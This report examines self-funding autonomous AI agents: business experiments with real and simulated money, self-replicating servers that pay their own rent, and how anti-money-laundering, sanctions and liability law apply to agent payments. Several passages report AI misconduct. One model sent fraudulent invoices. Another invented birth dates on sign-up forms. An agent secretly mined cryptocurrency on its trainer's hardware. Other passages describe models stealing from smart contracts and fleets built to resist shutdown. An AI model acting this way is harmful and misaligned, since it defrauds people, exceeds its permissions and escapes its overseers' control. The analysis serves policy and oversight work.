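| 4. Self-modifying | Also change its own code and methods when conditions change | No single company or administrator can |

A hosting company can stop a level 2 agent by switching off its server, even if the agent has a million dollars in its wallet and the keys are in protected hardware.

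Level 3 requires more than breaking even, because rent is due on every copy before it has earned anything. If hosts remove five copies a week, the agent has to start more than five working copies a week. Someone rich enough could pay for the copies even if the agent earned nothing, so agents don't have to reach the levels in order.

Qu and colleagues also describe three ways to divide the money. Each copy can keep its own earnings, all the copies can share a wallet with the developer, or each can keep a private wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. Those two would also be easier to investigate, since investigators could follow the payments towards a person.

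### Businesses run with real money

Current models recently had a chance to reach level 2. Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of real and simulated businesses, created *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three leading models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026. Each business received $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments. All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total.

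| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent about $65 per business on advertising and turned away willing customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Fable found customers but spent too much to get them. Faisal says its funeral-programme business took in $338 from two sales, and Andon Labs lists its loss as $503, so it must have spent about $840. All 12 sales in the test came through Google Ads.

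These losses exclude the cost of running the models, so the true shortfall was larger. But many human-run businesses also lose money in their first three days.

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven AI agents $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had no revenue and had spent about $2,800 on inference and $360 on purchases. Inference came to about $400 per agent, even though almost all of them had chosen to sleep for most of the test. At that rate, an average agent paying its own inference bill would have used up its $300 in a little over two days.

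Andon Labs has also had a Google Gemini agent called Mona running a café in Stockholm since April 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the café sold $5,700 worth of goods in its first weeks and spent over $16,000, some of it on setup. By November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many of those days Mona's inference cost at least as much as the café took in, so the café would have failed the break-even test even without paying for coffee, rent and staff.

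The best real-world result comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a Claude model ran small shops in the company's offices. Loss-making weeks largely ended in the second phase, which used models much weaker than today's. However, the customers were Anthropic staff, and people stocked the shelves and rescued the agent from bad deals. The agent also had to check with a person before every purchase, so it was not an autonomous financial agent in the sense used here.

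### Businesses in simulation

Agents do far better in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average bank balance of $15,515. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days and averaged $15,925 in net income, roughly 380 times its inference cost of about $42.

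The simulated businesses probably did so well because the simulation supplied their customers. Real customers have to notice a shop, trust it and prefer it to others, and the agents in Andon Labs' real test had to pay for advertisements to reach them. If so, inference is a minor expense for an agent that has customers, and cheaper inference will not make a business profitable without them.

Simulations can also reward fake trade, such as trading goods back and forth at inflated prices. *CoffeeBench* removes most of the profit from this by writing down unsold stock at the end of each run.

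In a simulation described in *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026), agents struggled to earn the energy they needed to keep running. Each small world had six agents, and each agent started with 38 units. An agent used 3 units a day and 0.08 per model call, earned more by solving cybersecurity puzzles, and dropped out when it reached zero. Across the 12 main worlds, the agents earned 944 units, roughly a quarter of the 3,840 or so needed for their days and model calls.

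Some agents lasted longer because others helped them. Of 34 gifts to agents that could not have paid the next day's charge, 32 were large enough to cover it. When the researchers let agents continue regardless of their balance, transfers in the matched worlds fell from 41 to 1.

Evidence on paid freelance work is older. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading agents completed about 2.5% of realistic freelance projects, but that result is weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. They also cite a developer who reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about ten cents a post at most, but it would cover the invented agent's costs of $22 a day and leave $46 for the week. The figure is the developer's own and covers only one good week.

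### Servers that rent more servers

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, went straight to level 3. They wrote software for a server that shares freely licensed videos, holds bitcoin and pays its own rent. After a person starts the first server, each one follows the same rules every 12 hours:

1. If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its bitcoin to the richest server it can find and lets its lease expire.
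2. If it has less than 30 days left, it buys more time.
3. If it could pay for a new server and still keep a reserve of roughly three months, it rents one, installs the software and gives the new server 40% of its remaining bitcoin.
4. Otherwise it waits.

The servers in the experiments ran on one workstation, with a private copy of the bitcoin network and an imitation of the hosting company, so no real money changed hands. Dogariu and Pouwelse describe their system as operating on real payment infrastructure. That is accurate for the design, but the results come from this test setup.

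In one simulated run, the first server started with €10,000 and earned no income. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last one expired on day 153. Copying made the fleet harder to shut down but used up the money much faster. A server costs €3.27 a day, so €10,000 would have kept a single one running for more than eight years.

In the other run, the servers received income and the fleet lasted 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths, until the workstation crashed. The researchers, not customers, supplied the income. They set it at ten times the rent, partly because about half the payments got lost in the simulated network. The run shows that the copying works when money is plentiful, but not who would pay for the service. Storage on the fleet cost about ten times the commercial rate, so customers would need a special reason to use it, such as wanting material that other hosts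 refuse to carry.

The servers do not use a language model to make decisions, so they are more like conventional trading bots than agents. They are also less independent than they look, because all of them are rented from one company and run code from a shared repository. Each server checks the repository every minute and installs whatever is there, so anyone who controls it can change all the servers at once.

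### Truth Terminal's gifts

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, is the usual example of an AI that became rich. Someone gave it a wallet containing a memecoin called GOAT, and the chatbot's promotion of the coin raised the holding's value to over $1 million, according to Marino and Juels.

Nearly all of that fortune began as gifts. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent the bot $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024. A stranger created GOAT a few months later, and admirers sent tokens to the bot's wallet. Andy Ayrey, who built the bot, also vetted its posts. The bot contributed publicity, much as Lobstar Wilde's fame later brought trading fees into its own wallet.

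A rising token price can pay for years of inference, but it isn't dependable income. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this type rely on a single source of money, usually a memecoin, so a change in one platform's policy can ruin them.

### Lawful income, unlicensed finance, fraud and theft

An agent told only to cover its costs could earn the money lawfully or unlawfully. Fable's businesses sold energy-code reports to builders, which is lawful, and an agent that spends such income on computing power is not laundering money.

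Unlicensed financial activity is easier to commit by accident, because the same service can be legal for a company that has permission. An agent that forwards strangers' payments for a commission may be running a money transfer business without a licence, even if every payment is legitimate. Some financial contracts are illegal whoever makes them. In *Project Vend*, the shopkeeper and its AI manager thought they were making a sensible bulk purchase when they prepared to agree a price for onions to be bought the following January, until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

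In a test by Bottleneck Labs, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. It had switched to sending invoices after email providers blocked it for sending too many messages. The test's instructions did not ask for fraud, which gives some support to a warning from Qu and colleagues that an agent rewarded for revenue may drift into crime if crime pays better. However, this was one model in one short test, and nobody paid the invoices, which Bottleneck Labs voided. Models also differ in whether they tell smaller lies. According to Faisal, Gemini 4 Neon twice invented a birth date to complete a sign-up form, while Fable refused to enter a false one.

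The honest businesses failed for lack of customers, which a thief doesn't need. Anyone who finds a flaw that exposes a smart contract's money can take it. In December 2025, Anthropic published tests of how much AI models could take from such contracts on copies of blockchains. Leading models of the time stole a simulated $4.6 million from contracts that real thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. This total is a poor guide to what an agent could earn, because the researchers already knew that those contracts had flaws.

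Another test was closer to what a self-funding thief would face. Two models searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total, and GPT-5's search cost $3,476. A thief using GPT-5 would have made $218 before other expenses. Models have improved a great deal since then, so such a search may now be more profitable, although developers can use the same models to find flaws first.

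An agent can also improve its finances by making someone else pay its costs. Marino and Juels cite an agent at Alibaba that opened hidden network connections and mined cryptocurrency without being told to. This happened during training, and the company's firewall flagged it. The agent had diverted processors that Alibaba was paying for, so the mining was closer to theft than to earned income. There appears to be no public figure for how much it mined, and no evidence that it spent any of it. The OpenAI research model that spent tokens from someone else's wallet also used a resource without permission, and neither agent went on to support itself.

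### When cutting off the principal is not enough

A self-funding agent can keep paying its own bills after its principal has gone to prison, gone bankrupt or lost interest. Ordinarily, if the police arrest someone who pays for a server by card, the card eventually stops working and the hosting company closes the account. Sanctions rely on much the same effect, because a blocked person can no longer pay suppliers through a bank.

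A large prepayment has the same effect for a limited time, whereas income can keep an agent running indefinitely. The invented agent, which costs $22 a day to run, could last 45 days on $1,000 even if it earned nothing.

Lawful income can make such an agent harder to stop. Suppose it sells weather summaries and uses the proceeds to buy satellite images from the sanctioned seller in the earlier example. Its customers have no reason to complain, and investigators who trace the money back find only honest sales. If the principal has no key to surrender, the authorities would have to identify and approach the hosting company, the language model provider or the stablecoin issuer. They would also need a legal basis for acting against an agent whose principal may have vanished.

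Groups of agents make this harder because they can support one another. The agents in Zhang and Shang's simulation rescued others that were about to run out of energy. In Dogariu and Pouwelse's fleet, a failing server instead sends its money to a rich one. An investigator who seized a server's wallet on the last day of its lease would probably find it empty, although the transfer would appear on the bitcoin ledger and point to the next server.

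### The people an agent still needs

Sceptics have good reasons to think none of this is close. An agent has to run somewhere, and its host can shut it down. If it uses a commercial language model, the provider can also close its account. An agent using an open-weight model doesn't need that provider, but it must rent powerful processors from somebody.

Getting accounts is a further obstacle. Xu notes that an agent cannot open a bank account or make a binding agreement without a legal entity to sponsor it, and that even a shell company needs human directors or beneficiaries. Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts for the 15 businesses in its test. Astra still made 21 requests for human help, and it refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, models could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity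 checks. Those models are now long out of date, though the checks have also changed.

Competition may be the most lasting obstacle. An agent that earns money with a widely available model has no obvious advantage over anyone else who uses the same model, including a company with staff, a reputation and access to credit. Rivals can copy a profitable service within days, and prices will then fall towards the cost of inference.

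Qu and colleagues accept that economic difficulty helps to explain why no fully independent agent exists yet, but argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow trade, or only some of the time, and that it can spread itself across several hosts and countries. They think central control limits how common such agents become but does not make them impossible. That is probably right, but it is a modest claim, because for financial crime it matters a good deal whether there are five such agents or 50,000. The real-money tests suggest that the number of honest ones will stay small until agents get much better at finding customers.

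The sceptical case is also weaker than it looks, because the people an agent needs do not have to include its principal. A mule, a freelancer or a careless hosting company would do. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the workers in Andon Labs' shop are legally employed by Andon Labs, not by the agent that manages them, so that agent does depend on its sponsor. But an agent with stablecoins can pay a stranger for an afternoon's work without becoming anyone's legal employer. The AI shopkeeper in *Project Vend* tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, before somebody told it that it had no authority to employ people and that the offer was below California's minimum wage.

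## Which anti-money-laundering duties reach an agent's payment

If an agent pays a freelancer in stablecoins from its own wallet, neither the agent nor the freelancer normally has any anti-money-laundering (AML) duty. The law places those duties on obliged entities, so a payment is checked only where an obliged entity handles it. The same purchase can go through several checks or none, depending on how the agent pays.

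Sanctions apply more broadly than anti-money-laundering duties. A US principal may not pay a blocked seller by any route, but an ordinary principal does not have to monitor payments for signs of laundering or report suspicions to anyone.

### A $500 purchase by card

Suppose a small design firm tells its agent to buy a typeface licence. The agent picks a $500 licence from a seller the firm has never used and pays with the firm's bank card.

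The first checks took place before the purchase. When the firm opened its account, its bank had to identify the firm and the people who own or control it. The seller's bank, or the payment company that lets the seller accept cards, had to do the same for the seller. Neither has a general duty to identify the agent.

Most shops are not obliged entities, so they don't have to ask who is buying. The firm's bank decides whether to approve the payment and monitors the firm's account, while the seller's payment provider monitors the seller's account. The Travel Rule adds little because FATF's standards exempt card purchases of goods and services as long as the card number accompanies the payment. The exemption exists because investigators can take that number to the bank that issued the card.

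If either bank suspects a payment, it may have to report it. FATF's standards set no minimum amount, but US rules generally require a report only when the suspicious activity totals at least $5,000. Ten linked purchases of $500 would meet that threshold, but a single one would not. A report would probably name the firm as the buyer, and the bank might not know that software had chosen the seller.

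### The same purchase between two self-hosted wallets

Now suppose the agent pays $500 in USDC from a self-hosted wallet to the seller's self-hosted wallet. If the firm bought the coins from an exchange, the exchange had to identify the firm and monitor its account. Under FATF's guidance, the exchange should also have recorded the sender and recipient when it sent the coins to the agent's wallet, but it had no company to pass those details to because that wallet is self-hosted.

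For the purchase itself, no obliged entity has to identify the buyer or seller, monitor the payment or report it. The agent signs, and the stablecoin's smart contract moves $500 from one balance to another. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a draft rule from four banking regulators and FinCEN, the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, gives almost the same case as an example of activity outside an issuer's identification duty: an individual pays a vendor for goods from a self-hosted wallet.

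The checks resume if the seller takes the coins to an exchange, which must identify the seller and can use the public ledger to trace the payment back to the agent's wallet. The seller could instead spend the coins without using an exchange. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) warns that exchanges may become less effective as checkpoints if people no longer need to turn crypto-assets into ordinary money.

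| Stage | By card | Between self-hosted wallets |
|---|---|---|
| Funding the agent | The bank identifies the firm | The exchange identifies the firm, if the firm bought the coins there |
| Choosing the seller | No AML duty on anyone | No AML duty on anyone |
| Making the payment | The firm's bank and the seller's side monitor it | Nobody has to monitor it |
| Details sent with it | The card number | None |
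| Paying the seller | The seller's bank or payment company has identified the seller | Nobody has to identify the seller |
| Cashing out | The seller's bank monitors the account | An exchange identifies the seller, if the seller uses one |
| Reporting a suspicion | Either bank | An exchange, about the part it sees |

A self-funding agent could avoid even the first check in the right-hand column. If it earned stablecoins by selling weather summaries and spent them on fonts, the money might never pass through an obliged entity. Such an agent is currently limited more by how little it can buy this way than by the law.

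### Laws without much enforcement

Some countries have AML duties for crypto companies but do little to enforce them. In FATF's July 2026 update, 83% of responding jurisdictions had Travel Rule legislation, up from 73% a year earlier. Of those with such laws, 60% had taken no supervisory or enforcement action under them, although the update's summary gives the figure as "almost half". Many of the laws are new, and FATF suggests that some supervisors are still setting up procedures or working with companies to fix problems.

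The firm could also use a wallet company abroad. Of the 114 jurisdictions that answered FATF's question about which companies need a licence, 50 require one only for companies created or located in their territory. Another 39 also require one for some offshore companies. FATF has found offshore companies that advise customers to hide their location or give false information.

Regulators worry more about direct transfers between self-hosted wallets, which received 58 "high risk" ratings out of 66. But only 31 of 133 jurisdictions said they collect and assess data on such transfers, so many of the ratings must rest on judgement rather than data. FATF could not say how large this traffic is because the figures it got from different companies differed too much.

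### Decentralised exchanges and the question of control

The agent might hold ether when the seller wants USDC. It could swap the ether at a licensed exchange or through decentralised finance (DeFi), where smart contracts carry out the trade. Whether a DeFi service has an obliged entity depends on who controls it, and FATF distinguishes three categories.

| Who controls the DeFi service | Do FATF's standards apply? | What follows |
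|---|---|---|
| Identifiable people or organisations | Yes | Countries should regulate them |
| People or organisations that nobody can readily identify | Yes | Countries should regulate them, but treat the service as unregulated if they can't enforce the rules |
| Nobody | No | Countries should find other ways to reduce the risk |

A truly decentralised service falls outside FATF's standards because they apply to natural and legal persons who run a financial business, and software is neither. If nobody controls its smart contracts, there is nobody for a supervisor to license and nobody to verify customers' identities or file reports. FATF still sees risk in such services, and it expects banks and exchanges that deal with an unregulated service to assess its safeguards and add their own, such as monitoring transactions on the blockchain.

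FATF suspects that many services in fact have controllers. Signs of control include the power to upgrade the contracts or change their settings, and a large share of the voting tokens or the revenue. When it announced the report, FATF (2026) cited the SafeMoon and Forsage frauds, in which the perpetrators secretly kept control of key functions and diverted large amounts of investors' crypto-assets.

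Someone who runs a website or app that gives people access to DeFi can also be a VASP, if they actively help to provide the financial service. This rule works well for human users because most of them need such an interface. An agent can often call the smart contract directly, so the operator of the website or app has no transaction to check.

Few countries have applied any of this. In the 2026 survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions (93%) had not identified a DeFi service in their territory that qualifies as a VASP. Four had licensing or registration requirements for such services, two had licensed or registered one, and one had taken enforcement action. Some of the 132 may have no qualifying service to identify, so FATF's announcement overstates the result when it describes them all as not having implemented the standards. However, only 26 of the 142 had assessed the risks of DeFi, so most cannot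 have searched thoroughly for qualifying services.

FATF estimates that the 20 largest DeFi protocols account for more than 70% of activity, so a few capable supervisors could examine most of the market. An agent looking for an unsupervised service could still use one of the smaller protocols.

### What a US stablecoin issuer owes

When an agent pays from a self-hosted wallet, the company that issued the coins is the obvious candidate for anti-money-laundering duties, because its smart contract carries out every transfer. The United States is now deciding how extensive the issuer's duties should be.

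Congress passed the GENIUS Act in July 2025 to regulate payment stablecoins. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. It will generally allow only permitted issuers to issue payment stablecoins in the United States. Exchanges and similar businesses will be able to sell Americans only those issuers' coins or coins from foreign issuers that meet certain conditions.

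US issuers already have some AML duties because FinCEN classes them as money transmitters. A money transmitter must collect identifying details for transfers of more than $3,000, six times the price of the typeface. The GENIUS Act goes further and treats permitted issuers as financial institutions. FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), the draft rule published in April, lists the Act's main requirements. An issuer must:

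- run an AML programme with risk assessments and a responsible officer
- keep records, and monitor and report suspicious transactions
- identify its account holders and look harder at riskier ones
- be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break the law
- maintain a sanctions compliance programme that includes checking the lists

US persons have long had to obey sanctions, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the April proposal would for the first time explicitly require a category of them to maintain an effective sanctions compliance programme.

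#### Holders who are not customers

Most people who hold a stablecoin have never dealt with its issuer, because issuers mostly sell to exchanges and other large companies, which pass the coins on. The June proposal limits the duty to identify customers to the primary market, which it defines as direct dealings with the issuer. It calls everything else the secondary market. Owning a coin or sending one through the issuer's smart contract does not make someone a customer.

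FinCEN and the banking regulators reason that a smart contract doesn't collect the information needed to verify identities. If every transfer made someone the issuer's customer, the issuer would have to identify users all over the world. The regulators consider this "nearly impossible" and fear that requiring it could cripple the industry, though they asked for comments on that assessment. PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) describes how hard it is to apply identification rules to coins that may pass through several wallets before anyone tries to redeem them.

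The issuer still has some duties in the secondary market. It must have the technical means to stop unlawful transactions, and it must obey a lawful order to seize, freeze or destroy coins or prevent their transfer, whoever holds them. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) says the April proposal covers a coin from issuance through secondary-market activity. The issuer of the $500 would therefore have to be able to freeze the coins in either wallet, even though it would not have to know who the design firm or the seller is.

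The seller might become a customer of the issuer by redeeming the coins directly with it. The issuer would then need the seller's name, date of birth (or date of formation, for a company), physical address and identification number. A post office box or virtual office would not count as a physical address. An agent has none of these details, so a person or legal entity would have to apply.

The June proposal wasn't written for AI, but it contains a possible model for such cases. An individual who opens an account for a child, or for a civic club with no legal personality, counts as the customer. Under the same approach, a person who opened an account for an agent would be the customer, and the agent would have no separate identity. Other proposals would identify the agent too.

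#### Where the rules stand

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and will supervise some stablecoin issuers, published its main GENIUS Act rule in October 2026. It covers reserves, redemption, custody and risk management, and takes effect with the Act. The OCC left AML and sanctions to a separate rulemaking, for which it had issued its own proposal in June, *GENIUS Act* (2026).

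The comment periods for FinCEN's two proposals closed on 9 June and 21 August. Neither proposal appears to have become final by early December 2026. The April rules would take effect 12 months after the agencies issue the final version, so issuers would not have to comply before December 2027 even if the agencies issued it now. Troutman, another law firm, expects a final identification rule in 2027 and compliance a year later. FinCEN expects that rule to apply to roughly 50 issuers at first.

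The Act will therefore take effect more than ten months before the detailed AML rules. Until those rules take effect, issuers will have some AML duties under the Act and their existing ones as money transmitters, but less guidance on how those duties apply to a stranger's wallet.

The rules will also have little effect on an issuer that doesn't want American business. FATF reports that after a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the Cambodian financial group mentioned earlier, the group launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised that it couldn't be frozen.

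### The European Union

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation applies from 10 July 2027. Member states currently apply national laws based on EU directives. The regulation will bind banks, crypto companies and other obliged entities directly, with largely the same rules in every member state.

The regulation requires crypto companies to assess the risk of transfers to and from self-hosted addresses and take measures to reduce it, and it bans them from keeping anonymous accounts. According to the recital on anonymous accounts, this ban does not extend to firms that supply self-hosted wallets but have no access to or control over them.

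A separate EU regulation on transfers of funds already applies the Travel Rule to crypto companies, with no minimum amount. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-hosted wallet, the company must also check whether the customer owns or controls that wallet. A $500 top-up for the design firm's agent is below that threshold. The regulation does not cover the agent's payment to the seller, because it excludes person-to-person transfers that involve no crypto company.

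The EU is also replacing its payment services rules, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. In the European Commission's original 2023 proposal, "agent" means a person or company that provides payment services on behalf of a payment institution. The proposal has no special provision for AI agents.

The closest fit is probably its treatment of payments that a seller initiates under the payer's mandate. The payer must pass a strong identity check when setting up the mandate online, but not for each payment after that. This would suit an agent that renews the same subscription every month, but would suit the design firm's agent less well, because the firm had given no mandate to the seller the agent chose.

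### The United Kingdom, Singapore and Hong Kong

None of these three jurisdictions appears to have an AML duty written specifically for AI agents. All three told FATF that they license or register crypto companies, cover stablecoin issuers, have enacted the Travel Rule and have taken enforcement or other supervisory action. FATF's assessors rated the United Kingdom (in 2022) and Singapore (in 2026) largely compliant with the Recommendation on crypto-assets, and Hong Kong (in 2023) partially compliant.

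Hong Kong treats stablecoin holders differently than the United States does. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's 2025 guideline for licensed issuers says that every holder's identity should be verified, even if the holder isn't the issuer's customer, unless the issuer can show that its other safeguards work. The issuer may have a regulated financial company or a reliable third party verify holders for it.

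If an issuer applied this strictly, the typeface could be bought only with coins sent from one verified wallet to another. The agent could still pay without a person's approval, but someone would first have to identify the person or company behind it. People without verified wallets could no longer use the coin freely, and that freedom is much of the appeal of stablecoins and part of what US regulators want to preserve.

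### When a helper becomes an obliged entity

The design firm does not become a virtual asset service provider (VASP) by using an agent. FATF's definition covers a person or company that, as a business, exchanges, transfers or safeguards crypto-assets for somebody else, or provides financial services connected with issuing them. The firm does none of this, because it is spending its own money to buy a typeface for itself. The agent can't be a VASP either, because it is neither a natural nor a legal person.

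A company that runs agents for customers probably qualifies if the customers deposit money and the agents spend it on the customers' instructions, because the company is then holding and transferring assets for others. This may apply to some of the hosting companies that Ling and colleagues found, which fund many customers' agents from one treasury. A host that spends its own money and bills its customers afterwards has a better argument that it is only selling a service.

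A wallet provider's duties depend mainly on who can move the funds. A company that keeps its customers' keys is safeguarding their assets, while a developer that publishes wallet software and never has the keys generally isn't. The June proposal in the United States excludes developers of such software from its definition of a digital asset service provider, but that definition applies only to the identification rule and doesn't settle their other duties. A company that must co-sign payments from a smart-contract account is harder to classify, because it can block a payment but can't make one alone.

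Listing products does not by itself give a marketplace AML duties. A marketplace that takes the buyer's money, holds it and later pays the seller may be providing a payment service. Many marketplaces hire a licensed payment company to handle the money. The duty then falls mainly on that company, even though the marketplace can see far more about the buyers and what they bought.

Facilitators, which relay x402 payments, may be the most important unsettled case. A facilitator can refuse to relay a payment but cannot change the amount or the payee. FATF counts people who actively facilitate a transfer as VASPs, which could include facilitators. But it also says that its standards generally don't apply to payment infrastructure, and a facilitator could claim to be only infrastructure. No regulator appears to have ruled on whether facilitators are VASPs.

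Agents could also complicate FATF's test for DeFi. Suppose an agent writes an exchange contract, keeps the power to change its fees and collects the revenue. If the agent answers to a principal, the principal would count as the controller under the test. If the principal has disappeared, then on a literal reading no person controls the exchange, and it falls outside the standards even though the agent is still running it. FATF doesn't discuss this case. Supervisors could look for a developer or funder who still has influence or takes a share of the profits, but they might not find one.

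### Is it enough that a person stands behind the agent?

One view is that the present rules are enough. Someone set up the agent, funded it or profits from it, and the law can treat its payments as that person's. FATF's standards apply to services regardless of the technology, and banks already identify a company without identifying every employee or program that uses its account. A new customer category for software agents might add paperwork without giving investigators any information they couldn't get from whoever is behind the agent.

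Supporters of this view can also point out that AML law has never covered every payment. Paying a stranger $500 in cash for a used bicycle involves no obliged entity either. The law's checks apply where money enters and leaves the financial system. This reasoning mostly works for the card route, although the bank would monitor the account better if it knew an agent was using it.

The opposing view is that having a responsible person doesn't help much if nobody is required to identify that person. On the self-hosted route, the only business that knows the design firm may be the exchange that sold it the coins, and a self-funding agent may never have used an exchange. Investigators might be able to trace the person after a crime, but AML duties are supposed to give them a name and a warning before they know a crime has happened.

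The comparison with cash also becomes weaker as the number of payments grows, because a person can carry and hand over only so much cash in a day. An agent could make 1,000 payments of $500 in a morning, to sellers in 40 countries. Unlike with cash, a public ledger would record every payment, but the payments would not create a duty for anyone to check the total.

AI did not create this gap. A person or a simple script can send the same payment between the same two wallets, and FATF warned about such transfers well before agents made many of them. But agents could make the gap matter more by adding to the number of direct payments and by spending stablecoins without needing to cash out. The case for regulating self-hosted payments is therefore stronger than the case for regulating agents as such.

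Identifying every holder would close most of the gap for coins whose issuers comply, but US regulators consider the burden too great. A narrower option would make facilitators obliged entities. The largest facilitator relays nearly two-thirds of x402 payments on Base, so a duty on a handful of companies would cover most of that traffic, at least until agents began submitting their own transfers. The design firm's agent could already submit its own if its wallet held a few cents of ether for the network fee.

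## Who is liable when an agent breaks the law

An ordinary business has no duty to watch its agent's payments for signs of laundering, but it may be liable if the agent launders money, cheats someone or pays a blocked seller. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), reporting an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, explains that under US law software cannot own property, take on obligations or bear liability. A court therefore has to attribute the agent's transactions to a user, a developer, a platform or some other legal person. Crimes such as laundering usually require some knowledge on that person's part, and it is quite possible that nobody had that knowledge when the agent acted.

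### What someone has to know

To be guilty of money laundering in the United States, a person must know that the money comes from some kind of crime. Wilful blindness, which means thinking a fact very likely and deliberately avoiding confirming it, counts as knowledge. The United Kingdom requires only suspicion, which an appeal court has described as thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist.

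Both tests concern a person's state of mind. An agent's log might contain the sentence "these deposits look stolen", but if nobody read it, it is doubtful that anybody knew. A principal who never opens the logs is probably just careless, but one who turns off the alerts after receiving a few faces a much greater risk of liability.

A company can normally be held liable for crimes its staff commit. If a bookkeeper launders money at work, partly for the firm's benefit, US prosecutors can charge both the bookkeeper and the firm. If an AI agent launders the money instead, there may be no guilty employee and so no crime to attribute to the firm. This gives firms a perverse incentive to delegate their riskiest work to software, although a prosecutor could treat the decision to delegate as evidence of what managers knew.

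A firm can be civilly liable for breaching US sanctions without knowing that it did so, though criminal penalties require wilfulness. The maximum civil penalty is a fixed sum of more than $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. OFAC's guidelines start far lower. For the research firm whose agent unknowingly paid $40 to a North Korean front company, the base penalty would be $1,000 if the breach was not egregious, or $20 if the firm also reported itself. But an agent can repeat a mistake quickly. If it bought 1,000 images at $40 each and OFAC counted each payment separately, the base penalty would be $1 million on purchases of $40,000.

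A person can commit some licensing offences without knowing that a licence was required. One is knowingly running an unlicensed money transmission business in the United States. A principal who lets an agent forward strangers' payments for a commission could commit this offence while believing the business was legal.

The UK also has an offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025. A large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The organisation's ignorance is no defence. But "agent" here means a person, and that person must have committed the fraud, so the organisation seems not to be liable under this offence if an AI agent acted without a human fraudster. The offence doesn't cover a failure to prevent laundering.

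### Four test cases

No court appears to have ruled on any of these scenarios involving an AI agent, so the likely answers in the table are inferences from ordinary US law.

| Case | Principal | Developer | Wallet provider | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal orders laundering | Guilty | Guilty only if it knowingly helped | Has AML duties if it holds the keys; guilty if it knowingly helps | Guilty only if it knowingly helps |
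| The principal says "grow this balance" and the agent commits fraud | Probably no crime before learning of the fraud | May face a negligence or product liability claim | Has AML duties if it holds the keys | Probably not liable |
| A fraudster tricks the agent into passing on stolen funds | No laundering, but liable if the payee is blocked | May face a negligence claim | Has AML duties if it holds the keys | Probably not liable |
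| Nobody can find the operator | Possibly liable, but out of reach | At risk if it kept control or a share of the income | May not exist | At risk if it carries on after learning of a crime |

**The principal orders laundering.** A person who launders money through an agent is as guilty as one who does it with a script, and the instructions they gave the agent may be the best evidence against them. But conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, so a principal working alone cannot conspire with an agent. Prosecutors would have to charge laundering or attempted laundering instead.

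A developer of a general-purpose agent is in much the same legal position as a company that sells accounting software, unless it advertises the agent for money laundering. Wallet providers face more risk under the UK's suspicion test. A provider that holds the keys and suspects that funds are criminal generally has to report this and get consent before moving them, or it risks committing a laundering offence itself. The company hosting the agent may never see the payments, so it may have no reason to suspect a crime.

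In Marino and Juels's example, a principal tells an agent to "grow this balance" and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which the principal didn't have. But once the principal finds out, anyone who knowingly moves or hides the proceeds may be laundering them. Victims could sue to get their money back whether or not anyone had committed a crime.

Nobody paid Qwen's fraudulent invoices in the Bottleneck Labs test. If the strangers had paid and the company had kept the money after learning how the agent had earned it, ignorance would no longer have been much of a defence.

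The developer's main risk is a civil claim. In *The Rise (and Risks) of AI Agents in Crypto*, Klungness and Rosenthal describe claims for negligence in deploying or managing the service, and product liability claims for a faulty design or insufficient warnings. They suggest that disclaimers and liability limits in the terms of service may help. But those terms bind customers, and the pyramid scheme's victims never agreed to them.

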